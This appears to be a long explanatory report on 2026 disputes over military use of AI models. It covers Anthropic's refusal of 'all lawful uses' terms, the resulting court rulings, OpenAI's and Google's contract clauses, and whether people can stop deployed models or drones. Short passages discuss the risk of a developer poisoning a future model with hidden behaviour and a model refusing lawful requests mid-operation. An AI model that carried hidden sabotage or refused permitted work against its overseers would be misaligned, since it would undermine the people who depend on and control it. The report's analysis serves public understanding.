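Anthropic raised questions about one operation. Under Secretary Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with one of the department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in that operation. He named no step the company took to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

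The ban on lethal autonomous warfare also does not cover a lot of military work. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. That use would be consistent with the ban as long as people decided on the strikes.

The Pentagon objects that a supplier should not be able to hold up an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the objection is fair, because a commander under missile attack may not have time to call. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

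Companies can also weaken their own terms. Shoker argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that these policies are vague and change often, which keeps leaders' options open. A limit in a signed contract should last longer than one in a policy the company can revise alone.

### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's public limit unconditionally rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language it published is narrower. It permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

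This condition may almost never apply, because neither statute nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each attack. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the directive doesn't prohibit autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

Suppose senior officials have approved a group of drones that hunts military trucks in a marked area. An OpenAI model in a data centre decides which drone attacks which truck, and no person approves the individual attacks. The published clause would probably allow this, because no rule requires a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon had skipped the senior review, it would be violating its own policy, but OpenAI might still have trouble invoking the clause, because the Pentagon could say that requiring a review is different from requiring human control.

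OpenAI could answer that the directive's requirement for human judgement applies to every weapon and is a form of human control. The clause would then cover any use that failed to meet that requirement. This would give the clause some value, because OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. But the clause would still prohibit only uses that the Pentagon already prohibits.

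The terms "independently" and "direct" are also open to dispute. If a model proposes targets and an officer approves each one in two seconds, the model is formally not acting independently. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" to prevent this kind of rubber-stamping, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). "Direct" might not cover a model that plans an operation or writes the software for a weapon. The clause's second half, on other "high-stakes decisions", applies only where the same authorities require human approval. The sentence after the clause repeats the directive's testing duties.

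The unpublished parts of the contract may be stricter. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's public limits, including the one on directing autonomous weapons.

Amodei also raised the problem in his memo that Hegseth can change the Pentagon's policy "unilaterally". OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must stay within current standards even if the rules change.

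The published wording only partly supports this reply. The sentence on testing includes a date, 25 January 2023, but the condition about human control has none, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that "Department policy" in that condition means whatever the policy is at the time. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) discussed the question in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* within days of the announcement. Lawfare observed that the public cannot assess how the freeze works without the full agreement, and that limits defined by outside rules leave the Pentagon to interpret them.

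The issue became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered an update of the directive. But even a fully effective freeze would only preserve the 2023 version, which is already loose. OpenAI's reply therefore addresses only the risk that the rules will get looser still.

### Custody of the model

Whoever controls the computers that run a model can switch it off, and Anthropic does not control the computers that run Claude Gov. It supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it after deployment. Anthropic told an appeals court in the spring that it had no "kill switch" (reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)).

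Anthropic cannot push updates to a deployed Claude model, so it has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model with prompts that resemble real tasks, comparing its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. The Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic can refuse to supply a replacement, but it cannot recall the model already in use.

The government at first justified the supply chain label partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Its lawyers later dropped this argument and said instead that the company might "poison" a future version. They offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such tampering. The lack of evidence was enough for the court, but it does not prove that the tests would catch deliberately hidden behaviour.

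OpenAI's "cloud-only" deployment means that users connect to a model running in a data centre instead of installing it on a drone. It does not specify who controls the data centre. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so OpenAI would need cleared staff or some other approved access to update its classifiers or close an account. The company says that it runs the safety software and could end the contract, but it has not described a way for OpenAI itself to shut down the model.

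Trump's June order makes OpenAI's position less certain because it is meant to stop suppliers from disabling such systems or materially changing them without approval. OpenAI's "full discretion" over the safety software is hard to reconcile with the order, since a new classifier that blocked some targeting requests could count as a material change. Senator Warren asked Hegseth in July whether OpenAI's terms had changed between the end of February and 1 May, so the published clauses may be out of date.

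### Whether cloud-only use rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this agreement because such weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself (edge deployment). This is a good argument for the last seconds of an attack, when a remote model would be too slow to steer the weapon.

But a weapon can be autonomous even if the model that selects its target stays in the cloud, because selecting a target and steering towards it are separate steps. Suppose a drone 300 metres from a road sends an image to a data centre. A large OpenAI model there picks out one truck, without any person choosing it, and sends back its position. A small program on the drone then tracks the truck and dives at it. If the exchange takes four seconds and the truck is moving at 10 metres a second, the truck will have travelled 40 metres. A camera with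 a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 350 metres at a distance of 300 metres, so the drone would normally still have the truck in view. The drone needs the link only once, before it dives.

Anthropic reportedly rejected a cloud-only compromise for this kind of reason. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic and its source close to the negotiations, reported that the company considered the boundary between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". OpenAI accepted a very similar arrangement hours later. The account comes from a single unnamed source, but the boundary is blurred even if the account is wrong. Networks can link drones on the battlefield to data centres, and armed forces will want to keep them connected to the most capable models. A cloud model could also write or improve the small program that runs on the drone.

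Cloud-only deployment still has advantages for shutdown control. The model's operator can keep a record of every request, and a drone that loses its link can get no new targets from the model. Cutting off the model would prevent further assignments but would not call back drones that had already received one. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out only autonomous weapons that run a frontier model on board, though it makes others easier to stop. For those that depend on a remote model, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers and its contract.

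### The terms Google and xAI accepted

Google's contract for classified work is also secret, but The Information has reported some of its language. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the contract says the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Unlike OpenAI's published clause, this one mentions target selection. However, "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the contract leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. It also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

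Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Axios considers the deal more permissive than OpenAI's for this reason. Nolan reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted terms similar to Google's, which is true at least of the general permission for lawful uses. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the contract as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This reply described the company's intentions and did not dispute Turner's criticism of the contract's legal force.

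Much less is known about xAI. It agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems and accepted the lawful-use standard. No public document describes its monitoring software or identifies who can shut the model down. The papers released to The Intercept contain no oversight section for either xAI or Google, but the government had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that their contracts lack one.

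### Who can stop the model

Under every arrangement in this table, the Pentagon can stop using the model. The developer's power varies much more.

| Arrangement | Can the developer block a request? | Can the developer shut the model off? | Who else can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Only through refusals trained in before delivery | No, though it can withhold future models | The Pentagon, directly or through its contractors |
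| OpenAI's agreement, as the company describes it | Yes, with its own classifiers | It can end the contract after a breach; its technical ability is not public | The Pentagon |
| Google's agreement, as reported | Through filters that it must help adjust at the government's request | It has no veto over lawful operations; its technical ability is not public | The Pentagon |
| xAI's agreement | Not public | Not public | The Pentagon |
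| A published open-weight model on military computers | Only through trained refusals, which the user can remove | No | The Pentagon |

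## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's limits on military use had stood for about two years before the Pentagon tried to remove them. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

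### How the negotiations failed

Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. That objection would weaken as models improved, but his objection to surveillance was partly about the law and would remain. He wrote that AI allows surveillance of Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address", and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

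An "all lawful uses" clause did not address Anthropic's objections to either autonomous weapons or surveillance. No American law forbids autonomous weapons, and if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was right, the law also permitted some of the surveillance the company opposed.

In January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the dispute was about values as well as engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

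Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay that discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview. Hegseth's January strategy had already required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, which left Michael little room to accept exceptions.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

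These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treats it as essential. The government could answer that a product can be both, because interference does the most damage where an army depends on the product most. But that doesn't explain why the government would compel a company it suspects of sabotage to keep supplying software.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered even work unrelated to the military, such as a company that sold boots to the Army using Claude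 to write its advertisements.

The formal justification came after Hegseth's post. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

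### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged his use of each in a different court. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military computers. Just Security describes it as a tailored power to override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems. The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under it can petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 does not provide for such a petition, so Anthropic challenged its label under that law, together with the orders of 27 February, in a federal trial court in California. It filed this case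 and its D.C. Circuit petition on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the government warn the company first? | The statute does not require it | Yes, except where national security is urgent |
| Who heard Anthropic's challenge | Judge Rita Lin, Northern District of California | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
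| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

The exception for urgent cases comes from the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The exception mattered because the Pentagon gave Anthropic no formal chance to respond before imposing either label.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin first blocked the government's measures temporarily, on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

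Lin's main finding was that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin found evidence of the motive in what officials had said and written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

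The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. She found no mention of a supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

The ultimatum is a problem for this part of her reasoning. Hegseth threatened the label two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied the threat to the contract clause, so a company that refused in silence might have received the same treatment. Amodei's essay and interview had appeared before the threat, however, so criticism could still have been part of the cause. The ultimatum is at least as much of a problem for the government. Signing a contract would not stop a supplier from secretly tampering with its model, so if signing would have spared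 Anthropic the label, sabotage was probably not the main worry.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it fair notice and a chance to respond before it lost its eligibility for federal work. She thought a hearing could have changed the result. Michael's memorandum relied mainly on the idea that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the company could easily have explained that it has no access to the model once the Pentagon deploys it.

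Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage. Michael had argued that restrictive contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin answered that a supplier who openly insists on certain terms is not secretly subverting anything. She added that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to put something harmful in an update, so Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

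The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to decide that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He told Congress that none was available, without discussing any. Under the Pentagon's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

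Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext. She cited the email of 4 March and the government's continuing interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would deal with a supplier it thought might sabotage its systems.

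The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute allowed the ban, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump lacked this authority, but she found the order unlawful as retaliation.

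### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The government did better from the start in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 label while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the litigation, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

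Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called this order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported. The ruling was preliminary, and the judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions". They asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude might not work the way the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Their worry is reasonable, and Anthropic had encouraged it by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

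In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability might justify testing all such models harder or buying none of them, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's. The government's explanation was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Any supplier could tamper with the next version of its model, but the Pentagon thought Anthropic was more likely to do so.

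The Pentagon refused in June to reconsider the label, MLex reported. On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems, or letting contractors do so, presented a national security risk covered by the law (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The judges thought the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, and found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution.

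The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent security grounds. Lin had found no urgency in the same events. She pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to deploy each new Claude model, so it could have heard Anthropic's side before deploying a new one.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority on whether Anthropic met the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that it "did fall within" the definition, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not", because the majority held that it did. That reading fits her remark to Anthropic's side in May that she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness", although Michael's memorandum accused the company of bad motives (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic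 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

The wording of the statutes may explain part of the conflict between the courts. One refers to an "adversary", a hard label to apply to an American company with a Top Secret clearance, while the other more easily covers the company because it refers to "any person" who might tamper with software. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed a narrower measure, the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin had to judge a government-wide ban and a boycott that nobody defended.

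Even so, both laws are about sabotage and malicious functions, and critics think the majority stretched the 2018 act too far. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats. The majority's approach lets security officials act without waiting for proof of bad intent, which a competent saboteur would hide. But it leaves a supplier with almost no way to show that it is trustworthy, because the Pentagon's suspicion doesn't depend on anything the supplier has done to its product.

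### What is in force in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit's decision stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems and those its contractors run for it. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping would be the cautious choice for a company that cannot easily separate its military work from its other work.

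Lin's ruling covers the other measures, which are the Section 3252 label and both orders of 27 February. She found all three unlawful and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the label and Hegseth's order set aside. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude, although no agency has to buy anything from Anthropic, and defence contractors may do business with the company on work unrelated to the Pentagon.

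The government had also appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. That court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the appeal could now resume. Neither appeals court has to follow the other. If they disagreed about the constitutional questions, the Supreme Court would have more reason to step in.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or by all the court's active judges. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

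On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Full appeals courts also grant very few such petitions.

### Who took sides

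Outsiders overwhelmingly supported Anthropic in court. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 friend-of-the-court briefs on Anthropic's side and one on the government's.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, which had accepted terms that Anthropic refused, submitted one of the 15 filings in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks and potential for "catastrophic misuse".

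Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also backed the company, as did former national security officials, 149 former judges and Leon Panetta, who was secretary of defense under President Obama. Other briefs came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians.

Technology trade associations joined for a more commercial reason. They told Lin that the government's actions had left members with "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that the same could happen to them without findings or process.

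These briefs do not show that 15 groups agree with Anthropic about autonomous weapons, because someone can think the Pentagon should have unrestricted use of AI and still object to the government punishing a company for refusing. Lawfare made a similar distinction soon after Hegseth's announcement, accepting that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but finding that the designation went beyond what the statute allowed.

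Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

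### What neither court decided

The cases were about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons are lawful or morally acceptable. Anthropic did not ask for a ban on them, and the Pentagon did not need approval for any particular weapon.

The judges also did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets. Lin accepted that Anthropic sincerely believed it was not, and the speech claim required no more than that. A court would have needed test results from conditions close to a real operation to decide whether the belief was correct, and neither side's arguments depended on such tests.

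The courts also have not decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to force an AI developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out the threat to use it. Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may insist on "all lawful uses" when it chooses suppliers, so Anthropic could win both cases completely and still have no right to sell Claude to the military on its own terms.

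### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The legal arguments stem from a disagreement about who sets the limits. The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must decide how the country uses force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces.

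Anthropic agrees with much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the military, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a company may set conditions when it sells to the military.

The argument against conditions is stronger for a general-purpose model than for most products. A missile maker knows what its missiles are for, but Claude can do thousands of tasks, and nobody can list in advance all those that might count as "lethal autonomous warfare". Suppose drones attack a base at night, and an officer wants Claude to assign interceptors without waiting for approvals. Under the "all lawful uses" clause, the officer need only follow the law and military orders, while under Anthropic's terms the officer must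 also guess whether a company would call this autonomous warfare. Michael's fear that a supplier will interfere in the middle of an operation makes most sense in a case like this.

Anthropic could do very little to interfere, because it can neither see how the military uses Claude Gov nor switch it off. This considerably weakens the government's argument, but it also means the limits protect people less than Anthropic's supporters might hope.

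A harder question is who should judge whether a model is reliable enough. Anthropic trained Claude and knows a lot about how it fails, while the Pentagon knows what its operations require and runs its own tests. If those tests showed that Claude could safely do something Anthropic prohibits, Anthropic's judgment would still prevail under the contract. As a possible compromise, the developer could state that it does not vouch for a use and leave the decision and the blame with the buyer, as manufacturers of many products do. Anthropic wanted a prohibition, and there is a decent argument for one. A disclaimer would not protect the people most likely to suffer from a targeting mistake, who are civilians and soldiers who never agreed to take the risk.

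The argument that elected leaders should decide also doesn't by itself justify "all lawful uses". Congress is elected too, and it has not decided whether a person must approve each attack. Until it does, the most detailed limits are in a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite. People who think companies should not make these decisions have good reason to want Congress to make them, because a statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. A limit in one company's contract doesn't bind other suppliers, and it binds the Pentagon only while it buys from that company.

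The harder a supplier is to replace, the closer its refusal comes to a veto. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. On that evidence, Anthropic had no veto, although replacing software already built into military systems takes months. The government's complaint would be much more serious if the armed forces came to depend on a single model that no other developer could match.

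## Whether people can stop a military system in operation

Contracts and court orders can't stop a drone that is already in the air. People can lose the ability to stop a military system if an enemy jams the signal or attacks come too fast to check. They may also depend on the system too much to give it up. And if machines replace soldiers, there may be nobody left to refuse an illegal order.

### When the link fails

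Jamming gives armies a reason to buy weapons that can operate without a signal, because software can finish an attack that jamming would otherwise have stopped. Designers have to choose in advance what such a weapon will do when it loses contact, since nobody can give it instructions afterwards.

| Behaviour when contact is lost | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone must save energy for the trip, and an enemy can send it home just by jamming it |
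| Loiter until the link comes back | A circling drone is easy to shoot down, and it needs another plan for when its battery runs low |
| Self-destruct or crash | The army loses the drone, and the blast or debris may hurt people below |
| Continue the attack | Nobody can cancel it |

A small drone loses much of its search time if it has to keep enough battery to return. If it can fly for 40 minutes and its search area is 15 minutes away, it can search for 25 minutes on a one-way mission but only 10 if it has to come back. An army that treats such drones as ammunition will be reluctant to give up 60% of the search time.

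Returning also requires working software. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and did not return as programmed. It entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. A year earlier, an American fighter had shot down a Reaper drone over Afghanistan after its operators lost control of it and it headed for the border. Shooting down the drone worked for one large, slow aircraft, but nobody could do it for hundreds of small ones.

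Self-destruction has a legal precedent. A 1996 protocol on mines requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. So states can agree on a measurable standard for a weapon nobody can recall. But a drone's timer would need to run for minutes instead of weeks, and it would not help with a mistake made before it expired.

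People's ability to stop a weapon when its communications are jammed depends largely on whether it needs a signal to attack or a signal to stop. Jamming prevents the attack if the weapon needs fresh permission from a person, but if the weapon attacks unless someone sends a stop command, jamming blocks that command. Requiring permission is much safer for bystanders, but it gives the enemy an easy way to prevent attacks.

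A reasonable compromise is to give the drone an approval that expires. For example, an operator picks a truck and approves the attack, and the drone has 30 seconds to hit that truck, with or without a link to the operator. At 30 metres a second, it can cover 900 metres, which is most of the stretch where terrain and jammers are most likely to cut the signal. If the drone loses the truck or runs out of time, it breaks off the attack. A person still chooses the target, and nobody has to rely on the software to find another.

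Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without a radio signal to jam. Jamming therefore does not force an army to let software choose targets. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. The pressure to let software choose targets is greatest beyond the fibre's reach, where a drone may have no dependable link for most of its flight.

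### When there are too many targets to check

A working link doesn't help if the operator has no time to think. Suppose software proposes 30 targets a minute, and a proper review of each takes 20 seconds. Each minute's proposals then take 600 seconds to review, which requires ten reviewers working without a break. Three reviewers would have only six seconds per target. Each could still veto a target, and the arrangement would satisfy the "five-second rule" that one advocacy group has proposed to Congress. But six seconds is barely enough to look at an image and read a label, and far too short to ask where the information came from.

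On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the battery had received no signal identifying it as friendly. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

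Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that a headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in charge had the authority to stop the attack but did not realise that readying the launchers would start it.

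The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended involving operators more. The board also found that the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. A slower system might not have hit the two aircraft, but it might also have let some of those missiles through.

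Missile defence has to be fast because missiles arrive quickly. An army that draws up a list of people to kill has more choice about its pace, which makes the reporting on Lavender, an Israeli program that ranks residents of Gaza, more troubling. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said they often checked little more than whether the person was a man. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 people reportedly on the list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Carrer and colleagues note that critics describe Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli targeting program, as automated assassination pipelines.

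The Israeli army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since a program that combines intelligence records into a score could be called a database or an AI system. But how long the review took is a question of fact. The similar accounts from six officers are good evidence that some units worked this way, though not that every unit did throughout the war. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle much of the question, but the army does not appear to have published any.

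More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them when something needed attention. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid missed about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

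A more recent experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, used a task closer to targeting. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw brief images and had to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. They were right about 70% of the time before they heard from the robot and about 50% afterwards.

None of the participants in these two experiments was a trained targeting officer with real lives at stake. Training probably helps, but Mosier and Skitka's group found similar errors among professional airline pilots. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with help from AI or a person. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it. An army that gives a million people a chatbot and a short course may therefore leave many of them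 at the level of knowledge where over-reliance is most likely.

The 2026 war in Iran is the largest and least transparent known test of these problems. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages one about every four minutes, far slower than 30 a minute. But this average counts targets in strike missions, not the proposals people had to look through, and it does not show the pace in the busiest hours. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that the Maven Smart System provided "real-time targeting and target prioritisation". Maven's users had built prompts and workflows with Claude, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Claude was therefore probably part of the process that brought targets to people's attention.

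The most useful missing figure is how often people rejected the targets the software proposed. If they rejected one in five, they were evidently checking. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because the software could have been excellent or people could have approved its proposals without really checking them.

An army can tell these apart by planting errors. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A targeting unit could add known false targets to its queue, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from striking them, and record how many its reviewers catch. It could also make the software wait for the reviewers. Three people who take 20 seconds per target can handle nine targets a minute, so the other 21 would have to wait or drop off the list. Some real targets would escape, and a commander under fire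 may not accept that. The delay would matter much less for a list of names compiled over months.

### When an armed force depends on a model

An armed force can have a working off switch for a system but depend on that system too heavily to shut it down. Under Secretary Michael says he noticed this problem after the January raid in Venezuela, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether Anthropic's AI had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if a refusal or a guardrail disabled the software in the next fight. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that his warning to Hegseth alarmed the Pentagon's whole leadership. Anthropic could not have switched off a deployed model, but the model could still have refused a request at a bad time because of how it had been trained.

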